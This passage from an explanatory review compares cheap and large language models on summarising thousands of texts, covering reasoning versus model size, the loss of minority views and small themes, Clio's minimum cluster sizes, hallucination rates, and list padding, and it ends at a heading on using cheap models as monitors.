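*UNICBench* (2026) gives some support to the idea that reasoning matters most for large counts. In its text tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 did about equally well with and without reasoning on most samples. Its average error was 46.9 with reasoning and 75.3 without, but a few very high counts accounted for most of that difference. Qwen3-8B, a small model, had one of the three lowest average errors, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro.

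### Reasoning compared with size

Reasoning can make up for small size on a short text but may not on a longer one. When Shan and colleagues hid five records in 1,000 tokens, reasoning raised the score of the smallest Gemma 4 model they tested from 36.7% to 100%, matching the 31-billion-parameter version. At 20,000 tokens, the smallest model reached 43.3% with reasoning, while the 26-billion-parameter version reached 93.3%.

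The Olmo models in OOLONG allow the clearest comparison, because they come in two sizes, each with a version trained to reason and one trained to answer directly:

| Olmo model | Synthetic, 8K | Synthetic, 64K | Transcripts, 55K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, direct | 29.88 | 21.54 | 23.80 |
| 32 billion, direct | 42.31 | 21.06 | 31.04 |
| 7 billion, reasoning | 46.44 | 33.32 | 22.42 |
| 32 billion, reasoning | 59.01 | 34.48 | 31.28 |

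At 8,000 tokens, reasoning added about 17 points at either model size, and the larger size added about 12 with or without reasoning. At 64,000 tokens, reasoning still added 12 to 13 points, but size made almost no difference. On the transcripts, size added seven to nine points and reasoning added nothing. The larger models are also a slightly newer release, so they differ from the smaller ones in more than size. Sandlund puts the score for random answers to OOLONG's synthetic questions at 16% to 23%. The two direct models scored close to that at 64,000 tokens, and a larger size may not help a model that is already close to guessing.

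For a collection of separate short texts, then, a buyer would probably gain more by turning on a cheap model's reasoning than by moving to a larger model that answers directly. For a long, tangled conversation, size may matter more. Reasoning also may not help every model. On online discussion threads in *LongSocialBench* (2026), an instruction to reason step by step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 51.3% to 61.2%, but OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, scored 0.2 and 2.1 points lower with it.

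More reasoning can leave a model with no answer. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B scored zero on synthetic OOLONG at every input length, because it almost always used all 256,000 of its output tokens before answering. The version that answered directly scored 55.81 on inputs of 8,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, gave no answer in 56.3% of the runs that Bertsch and colleagues examined, apparently because it tried to label every text before deciding which ones mattered. With GPT-5 nano, high reasoning effort beat low effort on short inputs, but the advantage disappeared beyond 64,000 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that higher effort encourages a model to label every item, which works only while the list fits in the context window.

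## Do minority views and small themes survive summarising?

A model that can find a rare complaint and count it correctly may still leave it out of a summary. DiFBench asked models directly for rare features, but the hospital manager asks only for a report, so the model has to choose which complaints to include.

### Summarising public opinion

The large experiment closest to the hospital's task is DeliberationBank, introduced in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions in the United States, from 300 people on each of ten questions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees. The other five were open, such as how AI had changed people's lives. Eighteen models summarised between 10 and 300 opinions at a time. The prompt asked for "an overall summary of the comments" and didn't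 mention minority views.

The researchers trained a small text-scoring model to score the summaries. To collect training data, they had five of the models write 750 summaries. Another 4,500 people each wrote their opinion on a question, then rated a summary on a five-point scale. They rated how well it represented their opinion, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would want policymakers to use it. Given a question, one person's opinion and a summary, the scoring model predicts these four ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

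This judge's scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement), compared with about 0.20 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the next best judge in that comparison. On two topics it wasn't trained on, school phone bans and flexible working, its correlation with human ratings of how well a summary represents an opinion fell from 0.47 to 0.20. The judge is therefore more useful for comparing averages over thousands of opinions than for deciding whether a summary covers one person's view.

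Some of the average scores over all four ratings were:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.622 |
| GPT-5 | 0.617 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 0.609 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.605 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.594 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 0.593 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.584 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.583 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.575 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.575 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 0.571 |
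| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.550 |

GPT-5 mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5, though within the margin of error, and Gemini 2.5 Flash beat the more expensive Pro. Scores in the Qwen3 family rose unevenly with size. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did as well as the 14-billion one, and the 32-billion model beat the 235-billion one. Design may explain part of this, since the 30- and 235-billion models use only 3 and 22 billion of their parameters for each token. One point on the five-point scale equals 0.125 in these scores, so the best and worst of the 18 models were only about 0.6 of a point apart.

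We can learn little about rare content from these averages, because a summary can be neutral and informative and still leave out an unusual opinion. The averages also stopped improving once a model had about 100 opinions to summarise. The order of the opinions didn't seem to matter. With up to 1,000 opinions in the prompt, GPT-5 mini and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model represented those in the middle about as well as those at either end.

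### Two definitions of a minority

To study minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about US tariffs and the other about how AI had changed people's lives. They defined a minority in two ways.

Under one definition, participants counted as a minority if they said their opinion differed from that of most people in the US.

The other definition was statistical. Software turned each opinion into a list of 384 numbers, so that opinions with similar meanings lay close together. It grouped the opinions by stance or topic and compared each one with its 20 nearest neighbours in the same group. The measure, called the local outlier factor, is the average density around the neighbours divided by the density around the opinion. A value above 1 means the opinion lies in an emptier region than its neighbours. On tariffs, the 10% of opinions with the highest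 values in each group counted as a minority.

Of the opinions that met at least one of the two definitions, fewer than 10% met both. One person who claimed to hold a minority view wrote that the effect of tariffs was uncertain and that more data was needed, which many others also thought. The statistical outliers included someone who thought tariffs would restart conversations about race and someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha.

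Summaries represented both kinds of minority less well than everyone else. For self-described minorities, the gap in the judge's score reached 0.08 on tariffs, or about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale, and was about 0.02 on the AI question. For statistical outliers, it averaged 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result.

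The gap hardly depends on the model. For statistical outliers, it ranged from 0.031 to 0.040 across models over all ten questions, with 300 opinions each, and the researchers call it universal. Even if size explained all the variation between models, switching from the worst to the best would close less than a quarter of the gap. A larger model may write a better summary, but on this evidence it represents unusual opinions only slightly more fairly.

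The judge may partly explain why the gap is so uniform. It learned mostly from ordinary opinions, so it may give unusual ones low scores whatever the summary contains. The random groups can't rule this out, because they also consist mostly of ordinary opinions. Ratings from people who hold the unusual opinions would show whether it does.

Some gaps may not be faults, since a short summary of 1,000 opinions has little room for a topic like kombucha. The outliers on tariffs make up about 10% of the opinions, but each may differ from the others, whereas the hospital's 20 patients all make the same complaint. DeliberationBank is therefore a better test of how summaries treat isolated opinions than of how they treat a small theme.

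### What the smallest models leave out

Model size has a clearer effect in *ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025), which tests whether summaries keep a document's main arguments. Elaraby and Litman gave eight open models 1,049 Canadian legal opinions and 40 scientific articles on computer graphics, one document at a time. The legal opinions are hard to summarise because sentences that state the issue, the reasons or the conclusion make up less than 8% of the text but about two thirds of the expert-written summaries.

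GPT-4o broke each essential argument into single facts, and another model checked whether each fact was correct, incorrect or missing in the summary. An argument's score is the share of its facts that appear correctly in the summary, and a summary's score is the average of its argument scores.

| Summary written by | Legal opinions | Scientific articles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 72.2% | 79.7% |
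| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 72.5% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 71.0% | 75.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 53.9% | 62.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 67.8% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 63.9% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 54.5% | 63.1% |
| Mistral, 8 billion | 60.8% | 69.7% |
| People | 98.2% | 81.3% |

Coverage drops sharply below three billion parameters. Above that, the Qwen models nearly level off on legal opinions, while Llama gains another four points between three and eight billion. The model family also matters, since Qwen with three billion parameters covered more than Mistral with eight billion. People's near-perfect score on the legal opinions is somewhat inflated, because their summaries contain the labels that mark which arguments matter.

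The models omitted far more facts than they misstated. On the legal opinions, the largest Qwen model omitted 28.7% of the facts and misstated 3.1%, and the smallest omitted 46.9% and misstated 4.9%. Every model drew mostly on the beginning and end of the text, which suits scientific articles better than legal opinions. On the legal opinions, the models also covered the court's conclusions better than the issues and reasons behind them.

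Elaraby and Litman compared several models' scores for 87 summaries with those of two legal experts. Scores from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 correlated best with the experts' scores (0.64, compared with 0.59 for GPT-4o). But checking whether a summary states a fact is much easier than deciding which facts belong in it. The models that wrote the summaries had at most 14 billion parameters, so ARC doesn't show how much more a large commercial model would keep.

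### Fewer and broader themes

Social scientists use an established method called thematic analysis for tasks like the hospital's. A researcher labels passages of text with short codes, then groups related codes into themes. When models follow the same steps, their output shows where small themes disappear.

Jeldtoft and Yousef (2026), in *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis*, used Mistral 7B, a small open model, to analyse Danish interviews about family life between the 1950s and 1970s. The model coded one short segment at a time, consisting of two questions and their answers. It then drafted themes from 12 randomly chosen codes and went through the rest one by one, either placing each in an existing theme or setting it aside. Whenever 20 codes had accumulated, the model read 12 of them and could add new themes.

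From 291 segments, the model produced 10 themes and a human researcher produced 19. The model's largest theme contained 148 codes, almost a third of those it assigned, while the researcher's largest contained 54, or about 14%. The model put the code "limited access to child healthcare" under the theme "Struggles in Education", so someone who read only the list of themes wouldn't learn that anyone had mentioned healthcare for children. The hospital's privacy complaint could be hidden under "communication problems" in the same way.

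The reading seems to have gone well. Two experts who didn't know who had written the codes rated them for coverage on five segments. They gave the model's codes 3.40 out of 5, and those of three human researchers 3.13 on average. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that most of the detail disappeared during grouping. Jeldtoft and Yousef suspect the design of the workflow. Because the model compares each new code with existing themes, early themes tend to absorb later codes. They didn't run a larger model through the same steps, so we can't attribute the result to the model's small size.

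Parkington, Teferra and colleagues (2025) found that a more capable model also lost detail. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research*, they used GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, to analyse interviews with 99 healthcare workers who had taken part in a virtual-reality simulation of stressful decisions. One version of the model worked from the prompt alone, and the other could also consult a guide to thematic analysis.

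In 20 of the interviews, people picked out 428 relevant excerpts. The version of the model without the guide found 238 of these, the version with it found 124, and 190 (44%) were found by neither. Since 238 and 190 add up to 428, the version with the guide found none of the excerpts that the other missed, so pooling the two readings would have added nothing to the 238.

People identified nine themes, and each version of the model identified six. Three of the human themes appeared in neither version's list. The model also found no new codes after 15 to 20 interviews, whereas the human researcher needed all 99 to complete the codes for some topics. The workflow may have encouraged this, since the model combined its codes in batches of five interviews and looked for the ones that recurred.

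The human analysis was itself incomplete. The version without the guide picked out 88 excerpts that the human analysts had not, and both versions reported a theme of ethical considerations that was missing from the human codes for these questions. The 44% therefore measures disagreement with careful readers, and the model's true recall could be higher or lower.

### Counting and merging before writing

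A designer can try to protect minority views by making the model count opinions before it writes. *REFER* (2025) tested prompts of this kind and measured how biased the resulting summaries were. Across three sets of results, the counting step reduced GPT-4o's bias by 4% to 13% but increased Llama 3 8B's by 5%, 18% and 31%. Llama 3 70B became slightly less biased on two sets and more biased on the third.

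With a plain prompt, the two Llama models were almost equally biased, so the extra step created most of the difference between them. This is probably because the small model counts badly and then relies on its own wrong numbers. That would fit its size, though GPT-4o mini, another cheap model, improved by 17% on one set and got only slightly worse on the others.

In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) summarised film reviews, where critics often contradict one another. A large Qwen model first reduced each review to verdicts on seven aspects, such as plot, script and pacing. A program then merged the verdicts, so the model under test only had to turn the result into prose.

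The program measures the distance d from every possible description of the film, ω, to each critic's verdicts, K₁ to Kₙ. It combines these distances into a score, D(ω) = f(d(ω, K₁), …, d(ω, Kₙ)), and chooses the description with the lowest score. The choice of f determines whether a minority view survives. Suppose seven critics like the plot and three don't. If f adds the distances, "good plot" scores 3 and "bad plot" scores 7, so the merged verdict is "good" and the minority view is lost. If f takes the largest distance, both descriptions score 1. The program averages tied descriptions, so the merged verdict is mixed.

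For comparison, Aghaebe and colleagues gave the same models all the reviews and asked them to merge and write in one step. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries out of 10:

| Model | Coverage of opinions, one step | Coverage, merged first | Disagreement shown, one step | Disagreement shown, merged first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 1.45 | 6.89 | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 3.84 | 7.21 | 3.25 | 6.79 |
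| Qwen3, 4 billion | 7.09 | 7.03 | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 7.17 | 7.13 | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 7.03 | 6.88 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

Merging first greatly improved the two Llama models' results but made little difference to the Qwen models'. GPT-5 became worse at showing disagreement, perhaps because merging the verdicts removed detail it could have used. Size alone doesn't explain which models needed merging, since without it the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 did as well as GPT-5.

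The method is less promising for rare themes than it looks in the table. A model with 72 billion parameters did the reading, so the small models didn't have to find anything themselves. The seven aspects were also fixed in advance. If one critic in 500 warned that a film's flashing lights could trigger seizures, the warning would fit none of them and would never reach the merging step.

### How a minimum cluster size magnifies small losses

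Many systems group similar notes into clusters and report only clusters above a minimum size. A model with moderately lower recall can therefore miss a whole theme, because it finds too few notes for the cluster to reach that size.

Suppose 20 of the hospital's 10,000 comments (0.2%) complain about old addresses, and the system reports a theme only if it has at least 15 notes. If the model detects each complaint with probability r, independently of the others, the system reports the theme with probability Σ C(20, k) · rᵏ · (1 − r)²⁰⁻ᵏ, where k runs from 15 to 20 and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k complaints from 20.

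| Recall per comment | Expected detections | Chance that the theme survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 | 99% |
| 0.8 | 16 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 14 | 42% |
| 0.6 | 12 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2% |

A model with a recall of 0.9 almost always reports the theme, and one with a recall of 0.6 usually doesn't. The same difference in recall doesn't keep a common theme out of the report. If 600 comments mention unanswered telephones, the better model finds about 540 of them and the worse one about 360, so both report the theme. A manager comparing the two reports would see the same main findings and might conclude that the cheaper model was good enough.

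The threshold matters as much as the model. If the system required only 10 notes, the weaker model's chance of reporting the theme would rise from 13% to 87%. A second reading whose misses were independent of the first's would raise recall from 0.6 to 0.84 and the chance of reporting the theme to 91%. Another option is stratified sampling, which draws more comments from groups where the complaint is likely.

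Real complaints also differ in how easy they are to detect. If eight patients state the problem plainly and the model always finds them, while the other 12 mention it in passing and the model finds each with probability one third, average recall is still 0.6, but the theme survives only about 7% of the time.

A small theme can also be lost when recall is good. If a model detects 18 of the 20 complaints but words them differently enough that 11 end up in one cluster and seven in another, both clusters fall below the cutoff of 15 and the report omits them.

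### Clio, a deployed system with a minimum size

Anthropic uses a system of this kind to study how people use Claude. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system finds patterns in large numbers of conversations without staff having to read them. One of the system's aims is to discover "unknown unknowns", which are uses and risks that nobody thought to look for.

For each conversation, a model writes a short answer to a question such as what the user asked for. Software converts the answers into numbers that represent their meaning and sorts them into clusters with k-means, a method that assigns every item to the nearest of k centres. A model then reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and description. The system arranges the clusters into a hierarchy. It discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts.

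In the 2024 version, the cheap Claude 3 Haiku did the bulk reading and the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the titles. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, including $45 for Haiku's reading. Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (August 2026) attributes the reading to "Claude" without naming a version, so it doesn't show whether a cheap model still does it.

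In its main test, Clio sorted 19,476 invented conversations into 20 broad categories with 94% accuracy. The test involved no rare themes; categories averaged nearly 1,000 conversations each. In a separate check, reviewers judged 96% of 200 conversation summaries accurate. The main failure was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out some of the user's requests. When a conversation included harmful requests, the model usually kept those and dropped others, so rare content may survive better if it looks harmful.

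Clustering can lose more. Each conversation goes into a single cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. In a system like this, a complaint mainly about parking but also about an old address would probably be counted only under parking. K-means can also absorb a small theme into a larger neighbour. Suppose 20 notes about addresses fall into a cluster with 600 about telephones, and the model that writes the title is given 50 of the 620. On average, it would get fewer than two notes about addresses, with nearly a one in five chance of getting none.

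The minimum cluster size is meant to remove rare content. Anthropic says it prevents the exposure of low-frequency topics that might point to particular individuals. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from the system, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 conversations as an example of one the system would remove. With that minimum, the hospital's 20 complaints could never form a separate theme, even if the model detected every one. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small, so a published cluster may combine unrelated activities.

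The minimum is a number of conversations, not a percentage, so a larger sample can keep a rare theme above it. In the studies Anthropic ran for three outside research groups in 2026, each sample had about 250,000 conversations. A theme in 0.2% of conversations would appear in about 500 of them, ten times the example minimum, so even a reader with poor recall would probably detect enough to meet the minimum. Themes below 0.02% would still fall short. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially after privacy testers linked one cluster to a particular open-source project. It advises researchers to estimate how common something is by defining categories in advance and having the model sort conversations into them.

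## Do small models invent more themes?

A report can also contain an invented theme, such as lost blood samples that no patient mentioned, and the manager may investigate a problem that doesn't exist. Researchers call unsupported content "hallucination", but their counts of it often include three other kinds of error.

A model can report a real theme with the wrong frequency, for example by writing that "many patients" had test results sent to an old address when only 20 of 10,000 (0.2%) did. It can also report a theme generic enough to fit any hospital's comments, such as "patients value clear communication", or make a true statement that doesn't answer the question, such as a remark about parking charges when the manager asked about privacy. A wrong frequency can mislead the manager as badly as an invented theme, while generic and off-topic statements mostly waste space.

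The measured error rate can change tenfold depending on what counts as an error. *Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts* (2026) cites a comparison of three AI tools with human analysts on healthcare focus groups. The strict hallucination rate was 1.2%, but the error rate reached 12.4% when the count included partial matches and wrongly coded facilitator remarks.

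### How a summary can be 75% hallucination

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) report much higher figures in *From Single to Multi*. They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2 (72 billion) on one benchmark built from news articles and one built from conversations. Earlier researchers had generated these documents, each about 750 words long, from lists of known "insights", or pieces of information. Each model received two to ten documents and had to list the insights on one subtopic as bullet points. GPT-4o mini then compared the bullets with the known insights on that subtopic.

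The hallucination rate was the share of bullets that matched none of those insights. Average rates ranged from 20% to 45% for news and from 52% to 75% for conversations, depending on the model and the number of documents.

Under this definition, an accurate bullet on the wrong subtopic is a hallucination, and so is a platitude. If the documents contain four insights on privacy and a model writes ten bullets, about six will count as hallucinated even if all ten are true. Belem and colleagues didn't tell the models how many insights to expect, so a model that wrote too much got a high hallucination rate.

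The researchers also read more than 700 bullets by hand, from summaries of two documents. Of the 218 errors in the news summaries that focused on a subtopic, only about seven (3%) were fabrications. Distortions, such as presenting one person's opinion as a general claim, made up 11% to 36% of errors, depending on the model. Between 52% and 79% were generic or otherwise uninformative, and 23% to 87% ignored the instructions, usually by straying from the subtopic or repeating a point. These shares overlap because one bullet could have several faults. Fabrication was therefore rare, at least when the models had only two documents to summarize.

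Errors became more common towards the end of the list, although the first few bullets were also weak because models often opened with broad statements. GPT-4o and Gemini tended to close with a "takeaway". *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports a similar pattern when GPT-4o mini and three open models with seven or eight billion parameters summarized single long documents. A report that lists themes from most to least common would put the rare ones where errors are most common, so the manager can't avoid those errors by stopping early without missing the rare themes.

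In another version of the test, the prompt asked only for insights that appeared in more than one document. Hallucination rates rose by about 10 points for news and four for conversations. Most of the errors in the hand-checked news summaries were insights that weren't shared between the documents. The models in these cases overstated how common an insight was, whereas models in DiFBench reported common features as rare.

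The five models don't include a small and a large one from the same family, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of size. The models differed most when Belem and colleagues asked them about subtopics the documents never discussed and told them to answer "No insights found". GPT-3.5-Turbo still wrote a summary up to 79% of the time and GPT-4o up to 44%. Llama did so in only 29% of the news cases, so GPT-4o, the more capable commercial model, wasn't the most reliable.

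This result complicates the advice to ask a cheap model directly about each known risk. If the hospital asks about 50 risks and patients mentioned only 30 of them, the model may invent answers about the other 20. The models tested are from 2024, and newer ones may decline to answer more often.

### Topics a model can guess without reading

Generic themes are harder to detect than fabrications because they are usually true. *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) tested whether automatically generated topics help people learn about a collection. Half of the 120 participants worked with summaries of US congressional bills and half with 2,000 invented science fiction plots. They answered questions that required information from several documents, first from their own knowledge and then with one of four tools.

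The oldest tool, LDA, uses statistics to find groups of words that tend to occur together. Two others, TopicGPT and LLooM, use language models to write topics without human help. In the fourth, BASS, a language model suggests labels and the participant accepts or changes them. All four tools improved people's answers, with few significant differences on automatic measures. When other people compared the answers, they most often preferred those from BASS users.

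On the bills, people using any of the language-model tools gave better answers than LDA users. On the science fiction plots, TopicGPT was much less helpful because it produced one broad topic, "Science and Technology", and three subtopics for the whole collection. BASS users accepted 93% of the suggested labels for bills but only 62% for science fiction. Li and colleagues also describe TopicGPT inventing a topic, agriculture, for a mathematics dataset.

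A small check in the same study may explain the difference. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name likely topics without giving it any documents. More than 95% of its guesses for the bills were in the official list of topics, but none of its guesses for the science fiction plots matched. A report on a familiar kind of collection can therefore look accurate even if the model has barely used the text. For example, almost any model could guess that hospital patients complain about waiting times and parking, but it would be much less likely to guess that test results went to old addresses.

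Li and colleagues also ran TopicGPT's procedure with smaller models, though without participants. On the bills, Mistral 7B produced 317 topics, compared with 118 for Llama 2 70B and 73 for GPT-4. Mistral's sorting of the documents also matched the official categories less closely, scoring 0.09 compared with 0.21 for Llama and 0.23 for GPT-4, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The extra topics aren't necessarily invented, since a model that fails to merge similar topics will also produce a long list. In Jeldtoft and Yousef's workflow, Mistral 7B produced too few themes, so the number depends heavily on the pipeline.

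Researchers can't count invented themes just by comparing a model's list with a human one. *Thematic Analysis of Unstructured Clinical Transcripts with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that one model theme may match several human themes while others match none, and proposes reporting the share that match none as a "novelty rate". But a novel theme may be one that people missed, so someone still has to check the excerpts behind it.

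### Unsupported statements by model size

Better evidence on model size comes from summaries of single conversations. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had 28 models summarize 1,800 conversations of up to 32,000 tokens, including doctors' consultations, meetings and screenplays. The prompt was "Summarize the above conversation".

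Gemini 3 Pro, with some human review, listed the key facts in each conversation. Another model split the summaries into single facts and checked each fact against the conversation. Completeness is the share of key facts that the summary includes, conciseness is the share of its sentences that contain a key fact, and faithfulness is the share of its facts that the conversation supports.

| Model | Completeness | Conciseness | Faithfulness |
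|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.7% | 80.5% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 73.7% | 83.8% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 65.2% | 77.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.1% | 74.0% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.2% | 75.9% | 95.5% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 42.6% | 70.1% | 93.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 81.7% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.7% | 85.0% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 57.1% | 83.9% | 95.6% |

The cheaper models lose far more points by omitting facts than by inventing them. GPT-5 nano scores 16.5 points below GPT-5 on completeness but only 3.3 points below it on faithfulness. Both error rates nearly double, however. The share of missing key facts rises from 18.3% to 34.8%, and the share of unsupported facts from 3.6% to 6.9%. The summaries averaged about 22 facts each, so GPT-5 would include fewer than one unsupported fact per summary and nano about one and a half.

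The gap was larger for screenplays, which averaged almost 13,000 tokens. In these, 9.1% of nano's facts were unsupported, about three times GPT-5's 2.9%. Meetings were nearly as long, but the rates were only 4.3% for nano and 1.8% for GPT-5, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. The screenplays' large casts may have made it easier to mix up characters.

Mid-priced models invent barely more themes than expensive ones. GPT-5 mini scores within a point of GPT-5 on faithfulness, and Flash Lite scores within half a point of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhou and colleagues' automatic checker makes mistakes, so differences this small mean little, although two other checkers gave similar rankings.

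Very small models write unfaithful summaries much more often. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared two Llama models on news articles and short chats. Depending on the dataset, 64% to 83% of the one-billion-parameter model's summaries were unfaithful, compared with 17% to 30% of the eight-billion-parameter model's. These are percentages of whole summaries, so they aren't comparable with Zhou and colleagues' percentages of single facts.

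*HALoGEN* (2025) separates misreadings of the source from material a model adds from elsewhere, which is closer to an invented theme. Of 100 summary statements that were flagged by an automatic check and then examined, 17 were additions from outside the source, and one open model with seven billion parameters produced 11 of them. This fits the other results, but 17 cases are too few to establish a pattern.

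### More reasoning, slightly more invention

Model size doesn't predict the ranking on a leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting hallucinations. Vectara asked models to summarise more than 7,700 articles and counted the summaries that its own detector flagged as unfaithful. The cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate of unfaithful summaries, 3.3%. The rate was 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest model, and above 10% for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

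Vectara's prompt told the models not to infer anything, so a summary that drew a sensible conclusion from the article could count as a failure. The scores also depend entirely on the detector, and *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that both specialised detectors and language models acting as judges still struggle to identify hallucinations. The leaderboard is evidence that expensive models aren't always more faithful, but it is weaker evidence that Flash Lite is four times as reliable as Gemini 3 Pro.

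Most of the expensive models with high rates reason before answering, and Zhou and colleagues' comparisons of models with and without reasoning suggest that reasoning raises the rates a little. With reasoning, the largest Qwen3 model (235 billion parameters) included 68.9% of the key facts instead of 59.8%, but the share of unsupported facts in its summaries rose from 4.7% to 6.1%. Reasoning also made the 14- and 8-billion-parameter versions' summaries more complete and raised their unsupported shares by 0.4 and 0.3 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1's summaries were more complete but slightly less faithful than those of DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 without reasoning invented slightly less than the largest one with reasoning, but left out far more.

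Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step has less predictable effects. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025), this instruction lowered GPT-4.1's average score on one measure of faithfulness from 72.2 to 60.9. But the changes ranged from a 53-point gain on one dataset to a 49-point loss on another, and a second measure barely changed. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) finds that small reasoning models make more unsupported statements in their reasoning than in their final answers. A pipeline that saves the reasoning as notes could carry those statements into the report.

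### What a student learns from its teacher

None of these comparisons isolates distillation. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) comes closer by training the same 0.6-billion-parameter model on different teachers' answers. The task was to summarise and label news articles, with 401 for training and 93 for testing. One teacher was an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model, and another was the same size but answered directly.

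The reasoning teacher's students wrote better summaries overall. But on the 22 test articles that consisted only of short excerpts, 55% of their summaries were faithful, compared with 74% for the other teacher's students. Chaganti treats this as a tendency rather than a firm result because there were so few of these articles.

Distillation from the reasoning teacher didn't make the small model less faithful on average. It closed 12% of the faithfulness gap between the untrained student and the teacher, and 92% of the gap in writing summaries of the right length. This difference may explain the trouble with short excerpts. The teacher typically wrote three-sentence summaries, and a student that has learned to write three sentences may add material when the source supports only one. The same habit could lead a model to fill a report with extra themes.

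*Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025) also found that distillation improved news summaries in three of four small models. But the scores measured word overlap and similarity to reference summaries, and a summary can score well on these while including an invented detail.

### Asking for more themes

A model can miss fewer themes by listing more, but it will usually invent more too. Suppose it ranks possible themes by how well the comments support them and reports the top k. Raising k never removes a real theme, so recall rises or stays the same. The added themes have weaker support, so precision usually falls. If the collection contains R real themes and the prompt requires a larger number k, precision can't exceed R/k. With 20 real themes and 30 required, at least a third of the list must be invented.

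Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, measured this effect with eight open models and 558 real documents, such as emails and product reviews. They asked the models to list every item of one kind, such as the requests in an email, and compared a prompt that gave no number with one that asked for at least three or five. When the document contained fewer items than the minimum, adding the minimum raised the share of lists that were too long from 34.5% to 55.4%. It had no such effect when the document contained enough items.

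Most of the padding was real text that didn't belong in the list. For example, when given an email with one request, a nine-billion-parameter model listed the request, a sentence of explanation and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". About half of the extra entries would pass a check that their words occur in the document. When the researchers used automatic retries to tell the same model that its list was too short, the share of padded lists rose from 10% to 69%.

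Telling the models that fewer items were acceptable removed the padding effect on average, but the models then missed more real items. Belem and colleagues found the same trade-off when they filtered finished summaries. Their filters cut hallucinated content by up to seven points but also removed up to 6% of the relevant information.

Larger models padded their lists more when given a minimum length. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the minimum added an average of 1.24 entries to the 27-billion-parameter model's lists and 0.62 to the nine-billion-parameter model's. The two-billion-parameter model's result was too uncertain to interpret, and the smallest model's lists became shorter. This pattern probably reflects how well the models follow instructions rather than how honest they are, since one of the two smallest often failed to write a readable list. A manager who asks for 30 themes may therefore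 get more padding from a better model.

A smaller model might trade recall for precision, reporting less but keeping more of it relevant. Or it might be worse at telling real themes from false ones, and lose recall without gaining precision. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the answer depends on the tier. The mid-priced models write less than their larger counterparts, but more of what they write is important. GPT-5 mini is eight points less complete than GPT-5 but three points more concise, and Gemini 2.5 Flash differs from Pro in the same way.

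GPT-5 nano is worse than GPT-5 on completeness, conciseness and faithfulness, and GPT-4.1 nano is worse than GPT-4.1 on all three. Stopping earlier can't explain this, because reporting less should have raised the nano models' precision. Zhou and colleagues used only one prompt, so they didn't test how far the mid-priced models could catch up if asked for more detail. Their prompt also asked for a summary of one conversation, whereas the hospital's model would have to find themes across thousands of comments.

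## Cheap models as monitors of other AI systems

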